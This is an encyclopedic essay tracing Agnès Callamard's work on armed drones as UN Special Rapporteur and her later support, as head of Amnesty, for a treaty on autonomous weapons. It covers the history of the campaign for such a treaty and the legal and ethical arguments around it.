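# Agnès Callamard and the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

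## Autonomous weapons and the first calls for a treaty, 2012 to 2018

Agnès Callamard is a French human rights expert who has been Secretary General of Amnesty International since 2021. From 2016 to 2021 she was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an unpaid independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council but does not speak for the UN. Her work in that post included a report on armed drones. She supports a treaty on autonomous weapons and argued for one in a 2023 statement. The campaign for a treaty began in 2012, and both Amnesty and her predecessor as rapporteur took up the subject before she held either post.

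### Three weapons

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Callamard's predecessor, Christof Heyns (2013), used nearly the same words in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* and noted that both the US Department of Defense and the campaigning group Human Rights Watch endorsed the definition. The definition depends on how the weapon comes to hit one thing rather than another, which is easiest to see by comparing three weapons.

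In a 2014 report reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter on the Special Rapporteurs' work, Heyns distinguished remotely piloted drones from autonomous weapons because human operators decide whom a drone targets and when. A crew on the ground watches the video, chooses the target and fires, and their distance from the target makes no difference to the definition.

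A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, which Heyns listed among the systems already in use in 2013, detects and destroys radars. If its operators store the signal of a certain type of radar and launch the Harpy, it attacks any transmitter that matches. The operators have chosen a type of target and an area, but not the particular radar, which they may not know exists. On a literal reading of the definition, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, although Heyns wrote in the same passage that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. He presumably had more versatile machines in mind.

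Instead of a radar signal, a weapon like this could attack anyone who matches a profile, for example a person on foot inside a certain zone with a heat signature of a certain size. The closest example on Heyns's list was a guard robot in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, which detected targets with infrared sensors. Humans operated it, but it had an "automatic mode".

Specialists often classify such cases by whether a human is "in the loop", as a drone crew is, or "on the loop", watching and able to override the machine. Heyns doubted that the power to override is worth much in practice, because the machine may complete its calculation in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no access to the information behind it.

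Most advocates of a treaty want something firmer, which they call meaningful human control. It requires a person to understand, direct and be able to limit the weapon's use of force. States dispute exactly what this involves. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, gave a fairly full answer in its 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. It said that the user should understand how the system works and the setting in which it will operate, should be able to anticipate the effects of an attack, and must be able to limit the weapon in time and space. For the Harpy, the limits on time and space matter most. An officer who launches it for twenty minutes over a stretch of desert, where the only radars belong to an enemy air-defence battery, has a good idea of what it will hit. If the same officer lets the same weapon circle for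 hours over a port city while the batteries below change position, the officer can only guess what it will hit and so has much less control over it.

The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The coalition would prohibit systems that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and all systems that target people, even under such control, because they "reduce people to objects". The drone would fall outside the treaty because its crew picks the target. The Harpy would probably be regulated, with limits on where and for how long an army may use it. The system with the human profile would be illegal. The two-tier approach does not itself require this last ban, since a state could accept both tiers but prohibit only weapons that escape human control, in which case a closely supervised sentry gun might remain legal. The coalition rejects this narrower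 prohibition on grounds of human dignity, an objection that better sensors would not resolve.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds anyone who uses such a weapon in war, with or without a new treaty. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Heyns gave several reasons to doubt that a machine could follow this rule. He argued that sensors were inadequate, that machines could not interpret context, and that programmers would have to turn the legal notion of a civilian into code. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and in a guerrilla war a fighter may differ from a farmer only in behaviour. In one of his hard cases, a machine must distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes.

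The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Someone has to weigh the two before the attack, and the value of a target keeps changing as the fighting moves. Lawyers ask what a "reasonable military commander" would do, and Heyns left open whether anyone could write that into a program. An attack with the Harpy can satisfy the rule of distinction but violate proportionality. The air-defence radars it targets are nearly always military objects, but the munition homes on their signal and does not detect an apartment block beside the transmitter. A person has to weigh the harm to civilians before launch, for every place where a radar might turn up.

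Heyns saw arguments on both sides. Robots would not act out of revenge or panic. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unknown figure at once, while a machine can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. One argument was that armies might even have a duty to use machines if they ever complied with the rules better than soldiers did. He concluded that autonomous weapons would probably meet the rules in some settings, such as returning fire on a traditional battlefield, and fail in others. Taken alone, that conclusion supports regulation at least as well as it supports a ban.

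Heyns had other reasons for going further. A robot cannot stand trial, and a commander may not understand its programming well enough to answer for what it does. He argued that if nobody could be responsible for a weapon's effects, its use should be considered unlawful. He also asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide who dies, including enemy soldiers. If it is, he argued, no degree of technical competence could justify using them.

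International human rights law, which protects individuals from abuse by states in peace and in war, is stricter about killing than the law of war. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. A police officer may use lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and must first try non-violent means as far as possible. A match with a sensor profile shows what someone looks like to an infrared camera, but doesn't establish that they threaten anyone's life. Heyns therefore expected that autonomous weapons would be even harder to use lawfully in policing than in war.

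### How the question reached the UN

An earlier Special Rapporteur, Philip Alston, had asked the General Assembly in 2010 to urgently consider robotic weapons. On 19 October 2012 representatives of seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. A month later Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and two days after that the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force". Heyns welcomed the directive as a form of moratorium.

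The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went public in London on 23 April 2013 with *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), which called for a pre-emptive ban on development, production and use. It was more certain than Heyns about the law, stating that such weapons would not meet the requirements of the laws of war. The campaign's *Terms of Reference* (2018) still sought a ban. On Stop Killer Robots' more recent *About Us* page, the coalition seeks a treaty to "prohibit and regulate". The change matters for weapons like the Harpy. The 2018 document defined fully autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets once activated, so a ban on all of them would, on a plain reading, cover the Harpy. A treaty that prohibited some autonomous weapons and regulated others would let armies keep it under conditions.

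Heyns's own report, dated 9 April 2013, called for a moratorium rather than a ban. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using these weapons until states had agreed on an international framework, which he wanted a panel of experts to propose. He put the burden of proof on those who wished to deploy them. States first discussed the subject in an international forum when he presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Twenty countries spoke. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*, none disputed that the matter was urgent, and only the United Kingdom openly opposed a ban, arguing that existing law was enough.

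### The Geneva convention and its veto

The discussion then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members ban or restrict particular weapons by adding protocols. A 1995 protocol, for instance, pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. The members meet every year and, at longer intervals, hold a Review Conference, which can give the convention's working groups new mandates.

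The CCW works by consensus, so a decision fails if any member state objects. *Report on Activities* (2018), campaign coordinator Mary Wareham's account of the November 2017 meetings, reproduced the mandate of the working group on autonomous weapons, which had to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". A state that wants no treaty can therefore object to the group's report, then to the next mandate, and later to any text that negotiators produce. Often it does not need to object openly, because other states weaken the wording to avoid an objection. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) described the result as lowest-common-denominator decision-making. One argument for the rule is that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the negotiations, and a treaty without them might bind only the armies least likely to use them. Human Rights Watch pointed instead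 to the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, which willing states negotiated in standalone processes.

In November 2013 the French ambassador who chaired the annual meeting proposed talks on autonomous weapons. Under the consensus rule a single objection could have stopped him, but nobody objected. An informal meeting of experts followed from 13 to 16 May 2014. After two more such meetings, the Review Conference of December 2016 created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is open to all interested states. Its first session in 2017 was cancelled because members had not paid their dues, and Brazil owed by far the most. Brazil settled its debt later that year and called for a ban when the group met in November.

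Wareham (2018) recorded in another *Report on Activities* that 26 states supported a ban by the April 2018 session. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law. China wanted to prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. Almost every state that spoke favoured human control, which some called "meaningful" and others "appropriate" or "necessary". Wareham saw this as convergence and thought negotiators could settle the differences. The agreement was weaker than it sounds, because a treaty's scope would depend on what the chosen adjective required.

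In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban that November. The CCW's members agreed only to continue discussions. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), Wareham blamed this on the consensus rule and the states that used it against "bolder measures sought by the majority". By the campaign's own count, 28 states supported a ban at the end of 2018, far short of a majority in a convention with about 125 members. There is more evidence of majority support for new law of some kind, but it depends on statements that the Non-Aligned Movement made on behalf of more than 100 countries. In May 2018 the campaign could list only about 32 countries that had said they wanted to negotiate.

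### Amnesty's part before Callamard

Published accounts disagree about when Amnesty joined the campaign. Amnesty International UK has called Amnesty "a founding member", and a Stop Killer Robots page calls it "a co-founder". But in August 2018, Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots* reported that Amnesty "has given its backing" to the campaign, which suggests that it had joined recently.

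The campaign's early records contradict both versions. The campaign named seven founders in its 2013 history and nine steering committee members in its launch statement, and Amnesty is on neither list. But Amnesty was a member by 15 November 2013, the date of a joint press release preserved in Article 36's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots*. *Campaign Delegation* (2018) lists two Amnesty staff for the April session in Geneva, four months before the Computer Weekly story, and by October Amnesty had a seat on the steering committee, according to *Steering Committee members* (2018). So Amnesty joined in the campaign's first year or so and was a founder only in a loose sense.

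By the following spring, Amnesty International (2014) had submitted a written statement to the Human Rights Council supporting a prohibition on developing, transferring, deploying and using autonomous weapons. It asked states that were not convinced to adopt Heyns's moratorium in the meantime, and it wanted the CCW to set up a formal expert group with a view to negotiations. Heyns could foresee the weapons complying with the law in certain circumstances, but Amnesty found compliance "inconceivable" without meaningful and effective human control.

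Amnesty also wanted to cover more weapons than Heyns had. Its proposed ban included "less lethal" robotic weapons, such as machines that fire tear gas, rubber bullets or electric-shock darts, because these can also kill and because governments could use them against demonstrators. Companies were already developing robotic weapons for police forces, though not yet fully autonomous ones. Amnesty argued that police decisions about force require human judgement and empathy, and officers who are accountable for their actions.

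Amnesty International returned to the issue of policing on 27 August 2018, as the Group of Governmental Experts opened its second session of the year. In its press release *UN* (2018), it called for new international law to ban fully autonomous weapons systems and keep humans at the core of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Its adviser on artificial intelligence, Rasha Abdul Rahim, said that states had "largely overlooked" the likelihood that police would use such weapons. She pointed to drones that can shoot electric-shock darts, and to Israel's use of drones to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza. She described those drones as semi-autonomous, so they are evidence of a trend rather than examples of the weapons Amnesty wanted to ban.

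Earlier CCW sessions had discussed these weapons in the context of warfare, but Amnesty asked the states in Geneva to take up law enforcement as well. In 2016, his last year as Special Rapporteur, Heyns had warned the General Assembly that there would be "a clear protection gap" if the Human Rights Council did not deal with such weapons in domestic policing, because no other UN body had the same role in that area.

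## Callamard's work on armed drones as UN Special Rapporteur, 2016 to 2021

As Special Rapporteur, Callamard could write to governments about suspected unlawful killings and run her own inquiries, but she could not compel a government to reply or share its evidence. Her work on drones therefore relies heavily on public statements, interviews and other people's studies.

Callamard presented her main text on the subject, *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 9 July 2020. The report, UN document A/HRC/44/38, deals with targeted killings, in which a state or an armed group deliberately kills someone it has chosen in advance. She concentrated on drones because she thought that states and institutions had neglected the deaths they caused. Snipers and special forces also carry out targeted killings, and she noted that some of her findings applied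 whatever the method.

### The second drone age

Callamard wrote that the world had entered a "second drone age". A few Western powers were the first to kill suspected terrorists with drones, but now many other states and armed groups had drones too. By her count, at least 102 countries had military drones in 2020, and around 40 had armed ones or were buying them. Eleven countries, including Nigeria and Pakistan as well as the United States and Britain, had allegedly operated drones since 2015 for purposes including the use of force.

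She also reported that at least 20 armed groups had obtained drones, a figure that includes both armed and unarmed models. In December 2020, Callamard and James Rogers, a scholar of war at the University of Southern Denmark, published *We need a new international accord to control drone proliferation* (2020). The article put the number of non-state actors that had used drones in combat at around 57, according to the university's summary, *James Rogers* (2021). The number is unlikely to have almost tripled in five months, so the two counts probably use different sources or criteria. Rogers (2024), in *De Gruyter Handbook of Drone Warfare*, later gave totals of at least 113 countries and 65 non-state actors.

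Callamard argued that drones spread because they make killing cheap and politically easy. A government may spend less killing a suspect than finding and arresting him. It risks no soldiers, and it can deny carrying out the strike because several states and groups in the same area may fly the same model.

Some military scholars think that she and Rogers exaggerated when they wrote that drones would soon "help decide the fate of nations". Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2021) quoted the line in *The Drone Revolution in Military Affairs* as an especially strong version of a view they rejected. They studied large drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that these had neither favoured the attacker nor narrowed the gap between strong and weak armies, partly because air defences and electronic warfare can defeat them. This is a good objection to the claim about the fate of nations,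 but it matters much less to the argument about targeted killing, since a suspect in a car has no air defences. The study also did not cover the small drones since used in Ukraine, where short-range drones had killed nearly 400 civilians and wounded over 2,600 by April 2025 (Goxho, 2026).

### The "myth of the surgical strike"

The usual argument for armed drones is that they are precise. *Drone warfare* (2017), a handbook chapter, described them as "lethal, precise, and situationally-aware" and as the weapon of choice against individual enemies who are hard to tell from civilians. A drone can watch a target for hours before its crew fires.

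Callamard called the surgical strike a myth, mainly because of problems with the intelligence behind it. A missile can land where the crew aimed it and still kill the wrong person because an informer lied or an analyst misread the data. She distinguished "personality strikes" on particular individuals from "signature strikes" on people with characteristics the attacker associates with terrorists, such as carrying weapons. She found it "immensely problematic" that metadata such as age and gender seemed to play a part in signature strikes. She wrote that mistakes were inevitable in both kinds of strike.

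The casualty studies she cited partly support this. Larry Lewis, an analyst who worked with classified US data from Afghanistan, found that drone strikes in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than conventional air attacks. Outsiders cannot check the classified data, and the comparison covers only one country for a short period. Lewis also told her that the United States had since taken steps to improve training and drone use, so part of the difference may have come from the crews and their procedures.

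Callamard also cited a study that attributed to drones more than 80 percent of the civilian deaths it counted in Yemen between 2009 and 2014, but she did not give the share of all strikes that drones carried out. If that share was the same, drones killed no more civilians per strike than other aircraft did. She also cited figures from the legal charity Reprieve, which found that missed strikes on 24 men in Pakistan had killed 874 other people, 142 of them children. These figures show how bad the failures were but not how often strikes fail, because they cover only men whom strikes missed.

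Together, the studies are good evidence that drones killed many bystanders, but weaker evidence that drones are worse than other aircraft. Official counts don't resolve this either, because the military's initial estimates in Syria and Iraq missed 57 percent of casualties, according to her interviews. Callamard accepted that better training, coordination and reviews of past strikes had reduced civilian deaths in armed conflicts, and encouraged armies to do more of this.

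### Who checks the strikes

Drone strikes often don't start the public debate that sending troops abroad usually does. Callamard found that most parliaments had no say over drone strikes in advance. Because drones also count as intelligence assets, many agencies could be involved with them without any being responsible. Courts had mostly declined to hear cases about killings abroad because they considered these political matters.

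Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council. Callamard cited a Harvard study which found that the Council formally responded to about a tenth of these reports between 1945 and 2018. Other UN members often did not learn that a report existed. She therefore argued that their silence could not count as consent to a wider right of self-defence, but worried that it strengthened the few states that wanted one.

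### Three bodies of law

In Callamard's view, a drone strike must satisfy three bodies of law at once to be lawful. She took this test from earlier work by her predecessor. *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones*, by Heyns, Akande and colleagues, had set out the same test.

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force on another state's territory only with that state's consent, the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. International humanitarian law applies only in an armed conflict, where it allows attacks on civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. International human rights law is stricter, requiring an imminent threat to life, and applies whether or not there is an armed conflict. A strike must be lawful under every body of law that applies, so a state with a valid claim of self-defence can still kill someone unlawfully.

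Some states and lawyers hold that where humanitarian law permits a killing that human rights law forbids, humanitarian law prevails because it is more specialised, a doctrine called *lex specialis*. Callamard thought the doctrine had little support in state practice and that real conflicts between the two bodies of law were rare. She wanted lawyers to read them together and consider the circumstances of each case. During open fighting, humanitarian law would largely determine whether a killing was lawful. Far from any battlefield, an attacker who could arrest the target should do so. The Supreme Court of Israel had reasoned in a similar way about civilians who take part in hostilities.

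She also accused a small number of influential states of interpreting the right to self-defence too broadly. She said they treated an attack as "imminent" without knowing when it would come, claimed a right to pursue armed groups anywhere, and struck inside countries they judged "unable or unwilling" to deal with such groups.

### The killing of Qassem Soleimani

On 3 January 2020 a US drone hit a convoy near Baghdad's airport and killed General Qassem Soleimani, commander of the Quds Force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. At least nine other people died, including a deputy commander of Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces. Callamard devoted a long annex to the case because no state had previously invoked self-defence to justify such a strike on another state's official in a third country.

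The UN Charter required the United States to show that an attack was under way or imminent. Its letter to the Security Council listed past incidents, including Iran's shooting down of a US drone about six months earlier, and gave deterrence as a purpose. President Trump and other officials had spoken publicly of imminent attacks, but the letter contained no such claim. Callamard concluded that the strike looked like retaliation, which the Charter does not allow. Iraq had not consented to the strike and protested to the Council.

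The killing might have been lawful under humanitarian law. If the United States and Iran were at war, Soleimani was a combatant and a lawful target. Under the "first shot" theory, any use of force by one state against another starts an armed conflict, so the two countries were at war. Callamard granted that there might be valid reasons for applying the theory here, since it would oblige the attacker to protect civilians. But neither government had said that it was at war. The theory would also turn one car and the road around it into a battlefield, in a country that was fighting neither side. She argued that if a single strike could create the war that justified it, soldiers anywhere in the world could become legitimate targets.

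She therefore applied human rights law and found that, on the evidence available, the strike was an arbitrary killing for which the United States was responsible. The United States had planned the killing in advance without any sign that it had considered alternatives. It had published no evidence of an imminent threat to life and had not shown that any of the nine people it killed posed one. In the annex, she mistakenly called the five Iraqis who died civilians after earlier giving them military status. This doesn't change the result, because outside war human rights law protects soldiers' lives too. She also found Iran's retaliatory missile strikes of 8 January unlawful.

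Some legal researchers disagreed, arguing that a conflict had begun in late 2019, when Iran and its "proxies" attacked US forces in Iraq, so Soleimani was an enemy combatant and the other deaths were proportionate. Callamard answered that they had ignored Iraq's sovereignty. Her reply is strong under the Charter but does not settle whether a conflict existed. That depends partly on how far Iran controlled the militias, and the United States had published little evidence about this.

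### Replies from governments

Governments mostly did not engage with this reasoning. AFP's *World entering new military 'drone age'* (2020) quoted US State Department spokeswoman Morgan Ortagus, who accused Callamard of "a special kind of intellectual dishonesty" and of whitewashing Soleimani's past. In the annex, however, Callamard mentions the sanctions against him and the abuses that activists attributed to him, and writes that he should have faced international justice. Iran's ambassador praised Soleimani as a defender of human rights, a view Callamard did not share.

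The European Union's reply, in EEAS's *HRC 44* (2020), was milder. It said that armed drones "are not illegal weapons" and that states may use them in line with international law, though arbitrary killings are never acceptable. Callamard had not called for a ban on armed drones, and several of her recommendations assume that states will keep using them. She asked those states to investigate civilian deaths and publish the results, and she asked exporters to check how buyers used the drones. She also asked the Security Council to debate every claim of self-defence in formal session, and the UN human rights office to report each year on strikes and casualties. Drone Wars UK's *New UN Special Rapporteur report on armed drones and targeted killing* endorsed the yearly report and her call for UN inquiries.

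Callamard also proposed a UN process to set standards for the use of drones. If that failed, she said, like-minded states should appoint experts to draft the standards.

### What she said about autonomy

The report does not discuss autonomous weapons or call for a treaty on them. The drones in it have human operators, who may "instruct strikes" from thousands of miles away. Its only recommendation that mentions new or existing treaties concerns the proliferation of drones. The AFP and UN News accounts of her remarks in Geneva do not include a call for a treaty on autonomous weapons either. The accord that she and Rogers proposed that December was also about proliferation, and the university's summary quotes them on "remotely operated" technologies. Her drone report does not adopt the position of Heyns, who had warned in 2013 that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", as Chamberlain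 (2013) reported.

UN News appears to have mistakenly described some of the drones in Callamard's report as autonomous. In its story on her speech, *All drone strikes 'in self-defence' should go before Security Council*, it reported that more than a third of the countries with military drones had "the largest and deadliest autonomous weapons". Callamard's report gives the same proportion, 35 of 102 states, but for the largest and deadliest *class* of drones, and AFP also wrote "class of drones". That class depends mainly on weight, and one of her examples was the Reaper, which a human crew operates.

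### From drones to autonomous weapons

After Callamard left the UN, she and Horn predicted in *Drones*, a 2024 handbook chapter, that the next generation of drones would probably be autonomous and fly in swarms, which could make weapons of mass destruction widely available. They thought the promise of better compliance with humanitarian law would likely prove as false for autonomous drones as the promise of precision had for earlier ones. They also expected autonomy to speed up the damage that drones were already doing to the international legal order, and they supported a legally binding instrument. Their summary proposes a ban on systems that "cannot be used without meaningful human control", but they presumably meant "with", because the literal wording would prohibit weapons that need human control.

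Other connections between her work on drones and autonomous weapons are inferences from her 2020 report, and she did not draw them there herself. Her criticism of signature strikes applies most directly. An analyst who selects a man because he is young and carries a rifle is matching him to a profile. An autonomous weapon aimed at people would do the same in software, with nobody to question the match before it fired. The criticism applies much less to a weapon that attacks only radars.

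Her legal test applies to any weapon, but it doesn't by itself support a new treaty. She needed only existing law to condemn the Soleimani strike. A government that opposes new rules could say that existing law is adequate and states should obey it, much as Britain argued in 2013.

Callamard's arguments about responsibility apply less well to autonomous weapons. She complained that governments hid who had ordered a drone strike and why, and she asked for disclosure and investigations. With an autonomous weapon, an investigation might find that nobody had chosen the person who died. The same problem affects her case for applying human rights law abroad. She reasoned that a drone strike gives a state power over its victim because it involves surveillance and "a specific decision to kill a particular person". A weapon that selects its own targets removes that decision, so she would have to rely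 more on another principle she cited, that a state must respect the right to life of anyone its military activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

The Americans who planned the strike that killed Soleimani knew whom they were attacking, where, and with what weapon, so a treaty requiring meaningful human control would not have stopped them.

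## Callamard's case for a treaty as head of Amnesty, from 2021

Callamard moved to Amnesty in the spring of 2021. AFP's *Amnesty's new boss* (2021) described her as unafraid to "cross swords with the powerful" and mentioned her investigation of the murder of the Saudi dissident Jamal Khashoggi. Amnesty had by then campaigned against autonomous weapons for about eight years, and its specialists still made most of its public statements on the subject.

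The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, held over five days in Geneva in December 2021, could have given the working group a mandate to negotiate, but it ended without agreement. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* blamed opposition from Russia and the United States in particular, and counted 68 countries in favour of a legal instrument. If all 68 belonged to the convention, they made up a little over half of its members, but the decision required consensus.

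Verity Coyle, a senior adviser at Amnesty, said committed states should now lead "an external process" like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Richard Moyes, a coordinator at Stop Killer Robots, also urged the majority to take the lead. Amnesty's press release did not quote Callamard.

### The Costa Rica communiqué

Callamard made her main statement on autonomous weapons in February 2023, after Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference on their social and humanitarian impact. More than 30 governments signed a communiqué there calling for new international law. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) later called it the Belén Communiqué and said that 33 Latin American and Caribbean states had endorsed it. As a regional text, it could not commit Russia or the United States.

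In her five-paragraph reaction in Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots*, Callamard said that autonomous weapons would kill without compassion, lacked abilities that the law requires and put civilians at further risk. She also worried about automation in policing. She wanted "legal red lines" that would preserve meaningful human control, and she welcomed the signatories' decision to work outside the CCW, where talks had stalled.

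The communiqué she endorsed called for prohibitions and regulations, not the total ban that the phrase "red lines" might suggest. She therefore supported a treaty that would outlaw some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, a narrower demand than Amnesty's 2018 call for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. The UN and the Red Cross made the same choice in August 2026, when they jointly urged countries to adopt "bans and restrictions", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

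The statement is too short to contain much argument, so most of the reasoning has to come from Amnesty's submissions and from allied groups. Better AI could weaken some of her claims, which concern what machines can do at present, but others would stand however capable the machines became.

### Killing without compassion

Callamard said that autonomous machines would make life and death decisions "without empathy or compassion". Compassion sometimes stops people from shooting. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes this argument in detail, saying that people have a natural inhibition against killing that a machine would lack. But Human Rights Watch granted, much as Heyns had, that a machine would not shoot out of fear or anger. It also accepted that the right to life does not strictly require compassion.

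These concessions leave open the empirical question of which effect is larger. If a well-tested machine killed fewer civilians than frightened soldiers did, the practical argument about compassion would favour the machine. Human Rights Watch replied that people can uphold the rights of others and face the consequences when they fail to, while machines can do neither. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection, which is about how many civilians die.

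Callamard's work on drones offers a better reply. An autonomous weapon with a bad target profile would fail in the same way as a drone strike based on bad intelligence, however accurately it fired. This is a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who says autonomous weapons will spare civilians, but it doesn't show that the weapons never could.

Combining prohibitions with regulations also weakens the objection. Such a treaty could leave in service Israel's Iron Dome and the US Phalanx, two missile defence systems with some autonomy that protect people by shooting down incoming weapons. The objection still applies to a machine that attacks people more carefully than soldiers would. Anyone who wants to prohibit all such machines has to accept that doing so might lead to some deaths.

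Some advocates do accept this, because they think letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity whatever the casualty figures. In a December 2021 paper with Human Rights Watch, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic quoted the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that anyone who kills must recognise the victim as a human being, understand the value of a life, and reflect on the reasons for taking it. The clinic argued that machines inherently cannot meet these conditions.

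But ordinary warfare often doesn't meet them either. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates may never see the people it kills, and the law of war permits artillery. An argument against autonomous weapons that doesn't also condemn artillery needs some other difference between them. The most plausible one is that the artillery officer chose what to hit and when. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons probably "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". This objection is about control, so it would apply even to a machine that somehow felt compassion.

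### Intentions, surrender and illegal orders

Callamard also said that autonomous weapons cannot analyse people's intentions, make complex decisions about distinction and proportionality, judge whether an attack is necessary or refuse an illegal order. She said they might also be unable to "recognize an attempt to surrender".

Most of these are claims about technology, and she stated them without qualification. Human Rights Watch was more careful two years later. It wrote that a machine might misread a threat "at least at this point", and thought it unlikely that any machine would ever interpret people as well as people do. It defended this forecast mainly by arguing that emotions and a shared culture help people understand each other. That explains how humans do the task but doesn't prove that a machine couldn't learn to do it another way. AI has improved enormously since 2023, so a treaty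 justified only by these limitations could lose its justification.

This might happen when someone tries to surrender. According to the Harvard clinic, a group of ten states argued at the Geneva talks in 2021 that the body language of surrender depends on culture and that biometric markers would miss it. Developers could reduce that problem with better training data, but they would have more trouble with a wounded man who cannot raise his hands, or with smoke between him and the camera.

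Problems with data may remain even if the software improves. Human Rights Watch gave the example of programs that already help armies choose targets by using mobile phone records. Phone masts give only a rough location, and even a better program could not establish with certainty from the records who is carrying the phone.

Better AI could do part of the work of assessing proportionality. A machine might estimate the number of civilians near a bridge more accurately than an officer could. But someone must still decide how many civilian deaths would be excessive for the sake of destroying the bridge, and no sensor can measure that. According to a Red Cross commentary cited by the clinic, such judgements are above all a matter of "common sense and good faith". Even if a machine might imitate a sensible officer's answers, one could still think that a person should have to give them.

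A government that orders soldiers to commit a massacre needs their cooperation, and some may refuse. Engineers could program a weapon not to fire on a list of hospitals, but whoever controls the software could delete the list. Better AI could make this problem worse by giving such a government more capable weapons that never refuse. Engineers could instead build weapons that judge their orders for themselves, but humans would then have less control over them, and Callamard wants the law to protect human control.

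### Policing

On policing, Callamard said only that Amnesty was concerned about growing autonomy in police and security equipment, "such as systems which use data and algorithms to predict crime". Crime prediction software was an awkward example, because it does not apply force and a treaty on weapons would not normally cover it.

Amnesty set out its case for a treaty in full on 24 April 2024, after General Assembly Resolution 78/241 had asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. Amnesty's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) covers both lethal and "less lethal" weapons, and argues that police could not lawfully use autonomous versions of either.

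Amnesty International based its argument on two sets of UN standards, the 1979 Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials and the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms. Under these, officers should persuade, negotiate and calm people down before they use force, and keep reassessing whether they need it. Suppose a man is holding a knife in a stairwell. An officer may notice that he is confused rather than aggressive, step back and start talking to him. Amnesty argued that a weapon programmed in advance could not do this.

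Amnesty also tried to rule out more adaptable machines. It wrote that a weapon that adjusted to subtle changes in behaviour would be inherently unpredictable and therefore outside meaningful human control. The argument is ingenious because it would make progress in AI a further reason for prohibition, but it proves less than Amnesty wanted. Police officers adapt too, and their superiors can still predict that a well-trained officer will not shoot an unarmed man. The important thing is that the machine reliably stays within limits, and testing could provide some evidence of whether it does.

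Human Rights Watch added that people may behave differently in front of a machine. They may not know what they are supposed to do, and the machine may mistake their fear for a threat. This could happen even if the machine were good at reading people. Human Rights Watch also thought a weapon was unlikely to be able to talk someone out of violence. That claim now looks weaker, because AI systems can hold long and fluent conversations, though a man with a knife might not trust one that was pointing a gun at him.

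Protests are harder still, because peaceful demonstrators may push and shove, wear gas masks or carry mock weapons, and a few violent people do not make the whole crowd violent. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against people at an assembly. Human Rights Watch also feared that the existence of such weapons alone would deter people from protesting. A government could frighten protesters with accurate weapons just as well as with faulty ones.

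Callamard's 2023 statement did not mention accountability, which had been central to her work on drones, but Amnesty's submission did. Under the Basic Principles, senior officers are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were using force unlawfully and they did not do everything they could to stop it. If nobody at the police station could have predicted what a machine would do, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a senior officer knew or should have known. New national laws might fill part of the gap, since the state would remain responsible under human rights law and a parliament could make police chiefs liable for any machine they deployed. A general declaration would do less than such laws. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a line in the Geneva draft stating that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but that line alone does not identify the person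 who should stand trial.

Amnesty also warned about discrimination. Many police forces already hold large databases of faces and other biometric data, and it would be "a short step" to feed these into a weapon. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva talks that developers can reduce bias but cannot eliminate it, and gave this as a key reason to prohibit weapons that target people. Police officers are biased too, so the argument depends on machine bias being worse. One reason to think it is worse is that the same fault would appear in every machine running the same software. Human Rights Watch gave another reason, which is that an operator who does not understand how a system reached its result may be unable to correct it in time.

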